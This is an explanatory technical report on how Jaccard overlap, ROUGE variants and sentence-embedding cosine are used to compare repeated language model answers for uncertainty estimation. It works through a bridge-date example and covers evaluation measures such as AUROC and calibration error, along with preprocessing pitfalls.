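# Similarity metrics for comparing language model outputs: Jaccard overlap, ROUGE and sentence-embedding cosine

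## Why compare several outputs of the same language model?

A text similarity metric is a formula that scores how alike two texts are, usually from 0 to 1. Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, ask a model the same question several times and use these metrics to measure how much the answers agree. They treat high agreement as a reason to trust the answer and low agreement as a warning.

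Most of these comparisons use one of three kinds of metric. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in either. ROUGE, a family of scores from research on automatic summaries, measures shared words, shared pairs of adjacent words, or the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Sentence-embedding cosine uses a trained encoder to turn each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

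One way to judge how far to trust a model's answer is to ask the question several times and compare the answers, which requires only their text. More direct methods have their own problems. A model asked for its confidence can overstate it. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that incorrectly answered a question about the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, then put its confidence at 100%. Another method is to use the probability the model assigned to its own words, but many commercial services do not reveal those probabilities. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that they can also mislead when a correct answer has several valid wordings.

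### Where the different answers come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With sampling, the same prompt can therefore lead to different texts, and one early difference can change the rest of the answer.

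The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model has written "The bridge was opened in" and the probabilities for the next word are 60% for 1932, 30% for 1923 and 10% for 1930. At temperature 1, the draw uses these probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 2, it takes square roots instead, which gives more even probabilities of about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches 0, the chance of drawing the most probable word approaches 100%.

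In practice, even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines article, Horace He asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because servers process requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. With code that made the results independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

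The variation that remains at temperature 0 is a side effect of server load, so it is a poor substitute for sampling. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, note that at temperature 0 every measure based on comparing answers gives degenerate results, because there is nothing to compare. Researchers therefore sample at higher temperatures. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, generated one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's final answer, and 20 more at temperature 1 to check it against. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, drew five answers at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, or 30 in all.

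Users of some recent models could not copy that second design. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for its Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 return an error if a request sets a non-default temperature. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user quoted a similar error that allowed only the default value of 1. Repeated sampling still works on such models, but testers can no longer use temperature to control how much the answers vary.

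### The assumption, and how it fails

This approach assumes that an answer resembling the model's other answers to the same question is more likely to be right than one that does not. Xiao and colleagues call this the consistency hypothesis. The reasoning is that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model should answer consistently when its training data settled the question and give varied answers when it is guessing. When Xiao and colleagues plotted 30 answers to each of a few questions by meaning, the right answers tended to sit close together, with the wrong ones around the edge or spread widely. These plots only illustrate the assumption on selected questions, and statistical tests of it come later.

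A model can repeat the same mistake, so agreement between its outputs doesn't show that they are correct. If the probabilities in the bridge example were swapped, with 60% on 1923 and 30% on 1932, twenty samples at temperature 1 would give 1923 about twelve times. Those twelve answers would agree with each other just as well as the 1932 answers did before, because agreement only measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

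Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors where the samples differed in meaning, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

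Agreement between samples is a less reliable sign of correctness on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, pooled 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate computer science course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. One of the two test sets was GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 gave the same option in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the GPQA cases, and that option was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, but in a smaller check on the newer Claude Opus 4.7, with ten samples on each of 48 questions, 36% of the high-agreement cases were wrong. Agreement was still a weak signal of correctness, with a positive rank correlation of between 0.20 and 0.59 for every combination of model, prompt and test set.

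A model sometimes settles on a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the subject. When Ding shuffled the order of the four options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions, so some of the apparent confidence was a habit of choosing certain letters. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used Ding's GPT-4.1 data to simulate a simple mechanism in which the model has a fixed preference among the wrong answers to each question and every sample is an independent draw. That alone reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among wrong answers on GPQA, and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The simulation does not explain where the preferences come from, but it suggests that drawing more samples will not help much, since they would only show the same preferences more clearly.

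The problem also affects diffusion language models, which start from noise or blanks and refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing from left to right. In *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), 13.4% of the wrong cases were stable, and in nearly all of those, all 20 runs gave the same answer.

A second model can catch some of these errors, though it is not clear how many. Tan and colleagues found that a large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error. Ding found much more overlap between GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models missed 15 of the GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. Fifteen questions is a small sample, though, and two models are far more likely to give the same wrong answer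 when there are only three wrong options than on open questions.

Disagreement between outputs can also mislead. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking, as of 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so a model may alternate between the two years because both are defensible answers. A similarity score does not distinguish uncertainty that comes from the question, which researchers call aleatoric, from uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, which they call epistemic.

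### From samples to a score

On a multiple-choice test, agreement between outputs can be measured by counting how many chose each letter. Free text needs a more complex procedure, which Lin and colleagues divide into three steps. A fourth step is needed to check whether the procedure works.

1. Draw several samples from the model for the same prompt.
2. Score every pair of samples for similarity. Twenty samples make 190 pairs.
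3. Combine the pairwise scores into one number, for example by averaging them.
4. Mark the answers right or wrong, and test whether the number from step 3 separates the right ones from the wrong ones.

Step 3 can produce an uncertainty score for each question and a confidence score for each answer. The uncertainty score describes how much the samples differ from one another, while the confidence score for an answer is high when that answer resembles the others. If nineteen samples agree and the twentieth does not, the question has low uncertainty but the twentieth answer has low confidence.

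Six short answers to the question of when a certain bridge opened will illustrate what the metrics do at step 2. The correct answer is 1932.

| | Answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| A | The bridge was opened in 1932 | right |
| B | The bridge was opened in 1923 | wrong |
| C | The bridge was not opened in 1932 | wrong |
| D | It first carried traffic in 1932 | right |
| E | 1932 | right |
| F | In 1932 the bridge was opened | right |

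The answers are invented. B swaps two of A's digits, C adds one word that reverses the meaning, D states the same fact in other words, E keeps only the year, and F reorders A's words. A metric that tracked meaning perfectly would group A, D, E and F together and separate them from B and C.

The usual alternative to the three metrics, a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, is designed to do that. It reads two texts in order and returns the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. In the example, A and F entail each other, and A and B contradict each other. The order of the texts matters. B entails C, because a bridge that opened in 1923 did not open in 1932, but C does not entail B. B and C are therefore compatible even under a measure that handles meaning well, although both are wrong.

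The procedure can use a similarity metric in two places. In step 2, the metric compares samples with each other, and in step 4 it may compare an answer with a reference answer to decide whether the answer counts as correct. Xiao and colleagues did both. They compared samples using Jaccard, ROUGE or embedding cosine, and they counted an answer to a question as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference, which is based on the longest common subsequence, was at least 0.5. For summaries, the threshold was 0.2.

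Step 4 can be done in other ways. For database queries, Xiao and colleagues ran each generated query and checked whether it returned the same result as the reference query. Lin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as an LLM judge, a language model that marks answers against a reference, and a human check found its marks about 95% accurate. The choice of method can change the conclusion. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of AI agents, found that consistent behaviour was associated with worse results on hard tasks for three of four models under one text-matching rule, but for none of them under another.

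### Three ways to grade the score

Suppose steps 1 to 3 have given a confidence score to one answer on each of four questions, and step 4 has marked the answers.

| Question | Confidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right |
| 2 | 0.7 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.6 | right |
| 4 | 0.2 | wrong |

**AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted as the cutoff moves. Here the right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and the wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The exception is the pair 0.6 and 0.7. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

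AUROC varies a good deal with the kind of error in the test. Zhang and colleagues report values between 0.61 and 0.85 for agreement as a confidence signal. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, a method that groups samples by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 when all the wrong answers in the test were scattered, but fell to between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were all self-consistent errors. The drop largely follows from the test's design, because every sample agreed on each of those wrong answers, so a right answer could at best match their entropy.

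**The accuracy-rejection curve** shows how accuracy changes as the system declines to answer the questions it is least confident about. With all four questions answered, accuracy is 50%. Dropping question 4 raises it to 67%, because two of the remaining three answers are right. Dropping question 3 as well removes a right answer and lowers accuracy to 50%, and keeping only question 1 gives 100%. The average of these four values, 0.67, approximates the area under the curve. If the system had ranked both right answers above both wrong ones, the average would have been 0.79.

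This measure is easier to explain to someone who has to use the system. On a trivia test with Meta's LLaMA model, Lin and colleagues raised accuracy from 62% to around 90% by keeping only the half of the questions with the best scores. However, the area depends on how good the model is. In the same study, random rejection gave an area of 87 out of 100 for GPT-3.5 on those trivia questions, while a perfect ordering gave only 55 for the much weaker OPT model. The area is therefore fair for comparing methods on one model and one dataset, but differences in area between models mostly reflect the models themselves.

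**Calibration error** is based on a stricter standard, that answers given a confidence of 0.7 should be right 70% of the time. A single answer is either right or wrong, so accuracy has to be calculated over groups of answers. The three answers above 0.5 form one group, with an average confidence of 0.73, an accuracy of 0.67 and a gap of 0.07 between them. The answer at 0.2 forms the other group, with an accuracy of 0 and a gap of 0.2. Weighting each gap by the number of answers in its group gives a calibration error of 0.10.

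A score can rank answers well and still be a poor estimate of the probability that they are correct. For example, halving all four confidences to 0.45, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.10 keeps their order, so the AUROC and the accuracy-rejection curve don't change. But the average confidence falls to 0.30 while half the answers are correct, so the calibration error doubles to 0.20.

Raw agreement is often miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, Ding reports an average agreement of 0.89, a majority answer that was right 48% of the time, and a calibration error of 0.41, the difference between the two. Ding does not treat agreement as a true probability, since with four options it cannot fall below about a quarter even if the model is guessing. People who build systems on agreement still need a cutoff, which ranking answers by agreement does not provide. If they can tolerate 5%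 errors among the accepted answers, they have to use marked examples to find what level of agreement achieves that, if any does.

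## What do Jaccard overlap and ROUGE count?

Jaccard similarity and ROUGE both count the words that two texts share, but they handle repeated words and word order differently. Neither needs a trained model, so you can check a score by hand. The calculations below ignore case and punctuation. Other choices can give very different scores.

### Jaccard similarity

If X is the set of distinct words in one text and Y the set of distinct words in the other, their Jaccard similarity is

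J = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Jaccard overlap divides the number of distinct words that occur in both texts by the number that occur in at least one. Lin and colleagues apply this definition to pairs of model answers. In the bridge example, answers A ("The bridge was opened in 1932") and B ("The bridge was opened in 1923") share five words and contain seven distinct words in total, so their similarity is 5/7, or 0.71. The score is the same whichever text comes first.

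The botanist Paul Jaccard used the formula around 1900 to compare the plant species growing in different places, and the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert had graded predictions with the same ratio in 1884. A set of species has no order or repeats. Treating a text as a set of words discards word order and the number of times each word occurs, so "New York, New York" and "New York" have a Jaccard similarity of 1.

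### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, where "gisting" means summarizing) in *ROUGE: A Package for Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* (2004). He built it to grade computer-written summaries without paying people to read them. He estimated that even simple human grading for one large summarization competition would take more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE compares the program's summary, called the candidate, with a summary written by a person, called the reference. It is still the most common metric in summarization research.

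The simplest version, ROUGE-N, counts n-grams, which are runs of n adjacent words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbours. The calculation has four parts:

- matches = for each distinct n-gram, the smaller of its two counts, added up
- recall = matches / number of n-grams in the reference
- precision = matches / number of n-grams in the candidate
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

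Taking the smaller count means that extra repetitions in the candidate add no matches. If "bridge" occurs five times in the candidate and once in the reference, it counts as one match. Substituting the formulas for precision and recall into the last line simplifies it to F1 = 2 × matches / (total n-grams in both texts).

Chin-Yew Lin's original ROUGE-N measured only recall. This suited summaries because the aim was to measure how much of the human summary's content the program had included. A program could raise its recall by writing more, but the competitions limited the length of the summaries.

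Recall is a poor fit for comparing two samples because it depends on which one is the reference, and neither sample is a standard for the other. For example, answer E is just "1932", which is one of the six words in answer A. Recall is 0.17 with A as the reference and 1 with E as the reference. Swapping the texts also swaps precision and recall, so F1 is 0.29 either way.

F1 has this property only because it weights precision and recall equally. Chin-Yew Lin's general formula for combining them includes a weight, β, that can make recall count for more:

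F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (recall + β² × precision)

At β = 1, this is F1. At β = 2, the score for A and E is 0.20 with A as the reference and 0.50 with E as the reference. Anyone reusing summarization software to compare samples should check that it weights precision and recall equally.

**ROUGE-L** replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Recall is the length of that list divided by the number of words in the reference, precision is its length divided by the number of words in the candidate, and F1 combines them as before. Two advantages over ROUGE-2 are that ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words and that there is no n to choose in advance.

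For summaries of several sentences, Chin-Yew Lin used a version of ROUGE-L that compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and pools the words that match. On answers longer than one sentence, its score can differ from that of the simpler version, which treats each text as one sequence. Lin's version also depends on how the software splits text into sentences. This report uses the simpler version.

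**ROUGE-W** is a version of ROUGE-L that gives more credit to unbroken runs of matching words. Answer C, "The bridge was not opened in 1932", contains all six of A's words in order, but "not" splits them into two runs of three. ROUGE-L gives these the same credit as one run of six. In ROUGE-W, the credit for a run of k words grows faster than k, for example as k², so one run of six would get 36, while two runs of three get 9 + 9 = 18. Taking square roots puts the result back on the usual scale. Recall is √(18/36) = 0.71, precision is √(18/49) = 0.61, and F1 is 0.65, against 0.92 for ROUGE-L.

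**ROUGE-S** counts skip-bigrams, which are pairs of words in the order they appear in a text, however far apart. A six-word text has 15 of them. A and B share the 10 that leave out the year, so their score is 10/15, or 0.67. Some versions limit the distance between the two words, such as ROUGE-SU4, which allows a gap of at most four words. It also counts single words, so a text with the right words in reverse order still scores above zero.

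Chin-Yew Lin tested these variants against human grades from three years of summarization competitions. ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, ROUGE-W and ROUGE-S did well on summaries of single documents, and ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L were among the best on headline-length summaries. But he compared each program's average ROUGE score with its average human grade, so the results show that ROUGE scores can distinguish better summarizers from worse ones when averaged over many texts. They give much less support to a ROUGE score for one pair of short answers, the starting point for consistency-based uncertainty estimates.

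### Scores for the bridge answers

The table compares each of the other five answers with A. All the ROUGE scores are F1.

| | Answer | Mark | Jaccard | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | The bridge was opened in 1923 | wrong | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| C | The bridge was not opened in 1932 | wrong | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| D | It first carried traffic in 1932 | right | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
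| E | 1932 | right | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| F | In 1932 the bridge was opened | right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

ROUGE-2 compares C with the reference A by counting the pairs of adjacent words they share. A has five pairs: "the bridge", "bridge was", "was opened", "opened in" and "in 1932". C has six: "the bridge", "bridge was", "was not", "not opened", "opened in" and "in 1932". Four pairs occur in both, so recall is 4/5 = 0.80, precision is 4/6 = 0.67, and F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73.

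ROUGE-L instead scores F using the longest sequence of words that A and F share, which is the four words "the bridge was opened". Both texts also contain "in 1932", but it comes after those four words in A and before them in F, so it cannot extend the sequence. Both texts have six words, so precision, recall and F1 are all 4/6 = 0.67.

All four metrics score the wrong answers, B and C, much higher than the correct ones, D and E. E has a ROUGE-2 score of 0 because a one-word answer contains no word pairs. Two samples that both consisted only of "1932" would also score 0, although strictly the formula then divides zero by zero and the software has to pick a value. ROUGE-2 is therefore unsuitable for questions with one-word answers.

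### How the scores are related

If no word occurs twice in either text, ROUGE-1 is just Jaccard on a different scale. Let the texts have m and n words, with s in common. ROUGE-1 is 2s/(m + n). The two texts have m + n − s distinct words between them, so J = s/(m + n − s). Dividing the top and bottom of the ROUGE-1 formula by m + n − s turns the top into 2J. It turns the bottom into 1 + J, because m + n is the number of distinct words plus s. So

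ROUGE-1 = 2J / (1 + J), and in the other direction J = ROUGE-1 / (2 − ROUGE-1)

For A and B, 2 × 0.714 / 1.714 = 0.83, which matches the table.

Researchers in other fields call this version of F1 the Dice score. In medical imaging, they use it to measure how well a program's outline of, say, a tumour matches a doctor's. *Optimizing the Dice Score and Jaccard Index for Medical Image Segmentation* (Bertels, Eelbode and colleagues, 2019) shows that Dice and Jaccard differ by at most 0.17, which happens when Jaccard is about 0.41 and Dice about 0.59, and that Dice is never more than twice Jaccard.

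The same amount of overlap can produce different Jaccard and ROUGE-1 scores. A cutoff of 0.5 on ROUGE-1 accepts the same pairs as a cutoff of 0.33 on Jaccard. ROUGE-1 always rises when Jaccard does, so the two rank pairs in the same order, as *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (2012) shows with a short proof.

Repeated words make the formula inexact. "New York, New York" and "New York" have a Jaccard similarity of 1 but a ROUGE-1 score of 0.67, because ROUGE-1 counts four words in one text and two in the other. Most answers longer than a sentence repeat words such as "the" and "of", so the formula is only an approximation for them.

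The Jaccard distance, 1 − J, satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two samples is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. So if two samples each have a Jaccard similarity of 0.9 with a third, they must have at least 0.8 with each other. The distance 1 − ROUGE-1 does not satisfy the inequality. For example, the texts "in" and "1932" each have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.67 with "in 1932" but share no words with each other. This can matter to someone who groups samples by linking each one to its nearest neighbour and assumes that everything in a group is similar.

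ROUGE-L can never be higher than ROUGE-1. Every word in the longest common subsequence appears in both texts, so ROUGE-1 counts at least as many matches, and both metrics divide by the same lengths. The two scores are equal when the common words come in the same order in both texts, as they do for A with B, C, D and E. They differ for F, where the order changes. No such rule holds between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. F scores higher than C on ROUGE-2 but lower on ROUGE-L.

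The third relation is a limit set by length. Two texts cannot have more words in common than the shorter word set contains, and together they must have at least as many distinct words as the longer one. So

J ≤ (size of the smaller word set) / (size of the larger word set)

The Jaccard similarity between a one-word answer and a six-word answer is at most 1/6, or 0.17. E reaches this limit against A, and no other one-word answer, correct or not, could score higher. For samples with 10 and 40 distinct words, the limit is 0.25. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L have a higher limit, which for texts of 10 and 40 words is 2 × 10 / 50 = 0.40.

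Chat models sometimes give a bare answer and sometimes add an explanation. A set of samples that mixes the two will have low pairwise similarity even if every sample gives the same answer, so uncertainty estimates based on similarity will be too high when only the style varied. Asking for answers of a fixed length reduces the problem.

Another option, the overlap coefficient, divides the number of common words by the size of the smaller set. A difference in length doesn't limit the score, and E and A would score 1. But E and C would also score 1, because C contains "1932" too. A and C would score 1 as well, because C contains every word of A. The coefficient doesn't penalize extra words, even when they change the meaning.

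### What word counts miss

**Different wording.** D gives the right year but words the answer differently from A, and their Jaccard similarity is 0.20. The two share only "in" and "1932", which the formula weights equally even though "1932" is the answer and "in" is a preposition. "It collapsed in 1932" would score higher against A, at 0.25, because it contains the same two words and is shorter than D.

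*ROUGE 2.0* (Ganesan, 2018) addresses this by adding variants that give credit for synonyms. In one worked example that counts only nouns and adjectives, this credit raises a summary's F1 from 0.73 to 0.91. The variants help when one word replaces another, such as "film" for "movie". They would probably do little for D, since a list of synonyms is unlikely to pair "first carried traffic" with "was opened".

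**A changed fact.** B has the wrong year, but its other five words are the same as A's, so it scores 0.71 on Jaccard and 0.83 on ROUGE-1. Both scores rise as the answers get longer. If two answers share k distinct words and differ in a single word, Jaccard is k/(k + 2) and ROUGE-1 is k/(k + 1). With 20 shared words, the scores are 0.91 and 0.95. With none, when both answers consist only of the year, they are 0. The same factual error can therefore produce a score anywhere from 0 to nearly 1, depending on how many other words the answers share.

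Many of those surrounding words come from the question. If someone asks "When was the bridge opened?", most samples will probably repeat "the bridge was opened" whether or not the model knows the year.

**Negation.** C contradicts A, but it has the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores of any wrong answer in the table. Adding one new word to a text of n distinct words gives a Jaccard similarity of n/(n + 1), which is 0.86 for six words and 0.95 for twenty. ROUGE-2 drops further, to 0.73, because the added word splits one word pair and creates two new ones. The drop does not depend on the meaning of "not", since "The bridge was officially opened in 1932" has the same scores against A as C does on all four metrics.

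*Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022), a doctoral thesis, makes the same point with four pairs of texts that have identical ROUGE scores: 14/15 on ROUGE-1, 10/13 on ROUGE-2 and 14/15 on ROUGE-L. A seven-word text and a copy with one word inserted in the middle get these scores. The difference between the texts matters much more in some pairs than in others. The thesis concludes that a high ROUGE score below 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for two texts to be similar as people understand it.

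**Word order.** Jaccard and ROUGE-1 do not depend on word order. This helps with F, where moving "in 1932" to the front of the sentence does not change its meaning. But "The bridge opened before the tunnel" and "The tunnel opened before the bridge" score 1 on both metrics even though they contradict each other.

ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L depend on word order, but they don't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. The bridge and tunnel sentences score 0.80 on ROUGE-2 and 0.67 on ROUGE-L, the same as A and F. A pair that agrees and a pair that contradicts itself therefore have identical scores on all four metrics, so no cutoff or combination of these metrics could separate them. Lin and colleagues list word order and negation as limitations of Jaccard.

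### How software changes the scores

Before counting words, a program needs a rule for what counts as a word. The table shows how some common rules affect Jaccard similarity in the bridge example. The first score in each row uses lowercase text without punctuation, as above.

| Decision | Pair | Usual score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep capital letters | A and F | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Split only at spaces, with a full stop at the end of A | A and E | 0.17 | 0 |
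| Remove common words such as "the", "was", "in" and "not" | A and B | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Remove the same common words | A and C | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reduce words to their stems | A and "The bridge opening was in 1932" | 0.71 | 1.00 |

In the first row, "The" and "the" count as different words, as do "In" and "in". In the second, "1932." with a full stop is a different word from "1932", so two correct answers share no words. If the software instead treats punctuation marks as separate words, two unrelated sentences that both end in a full stop share a word.

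Removing common words, often called stop words, has mixed results. It improves the score for B, because most of the words that A and B share are words like "the" and "was". Chin-Yew Lin also found that removing them usually brought ROUGE closer to human grades. But many stop-word lists include "not", and without it C becomes identical to A. Many also include "no", so removing stop words would reduce the answer "No" to an empty text, and the Jaccard similarity of two empty texts is zero divided by zero.

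Stemming cuts off word endings so that "opened", "opens" and "opening" all become "open". This lets a metric match some reworded text, but stemming works on spelling, so "build" and "built" remain different words.

A program that keeps only the letters a to z and the digits splits "3.5" into "3" and "5", removes the minus sign from a temperature, and reduces an answer in Russian or Chinese to nothing. The answers −89 and 89 could therefore get a perfect similarity score.

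These decisions are often default settings in ROUGE packages, where users may not notice them. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for generating text that cites scientific papers, reports that its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores rose by about 3 points out of 100 after a switch from one ROUGE package to another. It attributes the difference to preprocessing, because only one package applied stemming by default and the two also differed in how they split words and removed stop words. *Macquarie University at BioASQ 6b* (2018), an entry in a competition on biomedical question answering, reports that a Python version of ROUGE gave lower ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores than the original Perl program. It advises researchers always to name the implementation they used.

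The original Perl program may not follow its own published formula either. When Ganesan checked a new Java version against it, the original seemed to add 1 to every count for ROUGE-2 and above, which the formula does not mention. It was not clear whether this was deliberate. The effect would be small for summaries of a hundred words but large for short answers. If both the matches and the totals go up by 1, the ROUGE-2 score of A and D rises from 0.20 to 0.33, and the score of A and E rises from 0 to 0.29, although E contains no word pairs.

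*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that most left out settings needed to reproduce their scores. Differences in procedure were also common and made results hard to compare across papers. Thousands of papers had used nonstandard packages with errors that produced incorrect scores. Because authors rarely say which software they used, it is nearly impossible to tell which published scores are affected.

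How much this matters depends on how researchers use the score. If a different package raised every pairwise similarity by 0.03, the same questions would still look the most uncertain, and an AUROC would not change. But more answers could pass a fixed cutoff, such as the ROUGE-L score of 0.5 that Xiao and colleagues required of a correct answer. The changes are also not uniform, as the table shows. Removing stop words lowers the score for B and raises it for C, which can affect which samples seem to agree.

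### Where counting words is enough

Word overlap works best when there are few ways to say the same thing, most clearly when a question has a short answer and the prompt asks for the answer alone. If the samples are "1932", "1932" and "1923", the first two have a Jaccard similarity of 1 and the third has a similarity of 0 with both, so the comparison amounts to checking whether the answers are identical. Such answers have no surrounding words to affect the score and almost no room for a "not" that would reverse the meaning.

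Names are harder to compare, even when they are short. "Kennedy" and "John F. Kennedy" usually refer to the same president but have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. "George W. Bush" and "George H. W. Bush" are different presidents, and their similarity is 0.75. Numbers can also be written in different ways, and "7" and "seven" have a similarity of 0. Researchers can fix some of these problems by specifying the format in the prompt or converting numbers to digits before the comparison, but names usually need a list of accepted variants or a model that can identify the people.

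Word overlap also works well for structured output, such as code or database queries. A query in SQL, the standard language for databases, must use fixed keywords such as SELECT and WHERE and the exact names of tables and columns. A model cannot replace a column name with a synonym, because the query would fail. When two samples contain different words, it is often because they really disagree about which tables, columns or conditions to use.

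In *SIMBA UQ*, Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) estimated confidence from pairwise similarities between outputs for question answering, summaries and SQL queries. They used Jaccard as their main metric and wrote that, in their experience, metrics that treat outputs as sets of tokens work best for this purpose. They left out NLI-based methods, partly because an NLI classifier is unsuitable for output such as SQL, and noted that similarity of meaning is not what matters in every task. Their SQL results supported using simple text metrics.

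Their prompt may have helped, because it required the model to label the tables t1, t2 and so on whenever a query needed more than one, and to put that label before every column name. Otherwise, two samples could use different labels for the same table, which would needlessly lower their overlap.

Overlap between queries can still be misleading, because all queries share some words. Two of the examples in the same prompt are `SELECT document_id, document_name FROM Documents`, which lists the documents, and `SELECT count(*) FROM Documents`, which counts them. They answer different questions, but if we ignore punctuation and keep column names whole, they share three of six distinct words, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.50. Two English sentences with a score of 0.50 would usually be much closer in meaning.

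Small changes can also reverse the meaning of a query, just as "not" does in a sentence. Replacing MAX with MIN changes one word but returns the smallest value instead of the largest. Software designed for English summaries makes this worse because it removes punctuation, so the conditions `year > 1932` and `year < 1932` become identical and score 1 on Jaccard, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. For code, it is better to keep the symbols and count each one as a word.

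## What does the cosine between sentence embeddings measure?

Answers A and D in the bridge example both give the right year, but their word-count similarity is close to zero because they share only two words. Researchers train sentence encoders to map texts with similar content to vectors that point in similar directions, even if the texts use different words. These vectors, called sentence embeddings, usually have about a thousand numbers each.

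### From words to a single vector

Most sentence encoders start from a language model such as BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. They process a text in three steps.

1. The software splits the text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each one.
2. The layers of the network (12 in the smaller version of BERT, 24 in the larger) repeatedly update each token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens. By the end, "bank" has a different vector in "river bank" than in "bank loan".
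3. A pooling step combines the token vectors into one vector of fixed size. Mean pooling averages them position by position. Other options are to take the largest value at each position, or to keep only the vector of a special token at the start of the text.

Pooling alone gives poor results. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, compared cosine scores with human similarity ratings on seven datasets. Averaging BERT's token vectors gave a rank correlation of 0.55 with the ratings, and using the special first token gave 0.29. Averaging vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context, did better, at 0.61. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, which doesn't require sentences with the same meaning to have similar average vectors.

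Reimers and Gurevych therefore trained BERT further on about a million sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Two copies of the network with identical weights each encoded one sentence of a pair, giving vectors u and v. A small classifier predicted the label from u, v and the absolute difference between them at each position. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the classifier's errors. This took less than 20 minutes and raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.75.

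Other training methods use similarity directly. One trains the encoder to make the cosine of each pair of texts match a human rating of their similarity. Contrastive training, now common, uses an anchor text, a positive example that should be close to it, and negative examples that should be further away.

The training pairs therefore define what "similar" means. In one experiment, Reimers and Gurevych trained an encoder to place sentences from the same section of a Wikipedia article close together. In one example from the dataset, "Arnold joined the BBC Radio Drama Company in 1988" should be closer to "Arnold gained media attention in May 2012" than to a sentence about Arnold playing golf. The first two sentences come from the same section, but neither supports the other. An encoder can also do badly on subjects missing from its training. When Reimers and Gurevych trained one on arguments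 about two controversial topics and tested it on a third, its correlation with human ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.74 when all three topics were in the training data.

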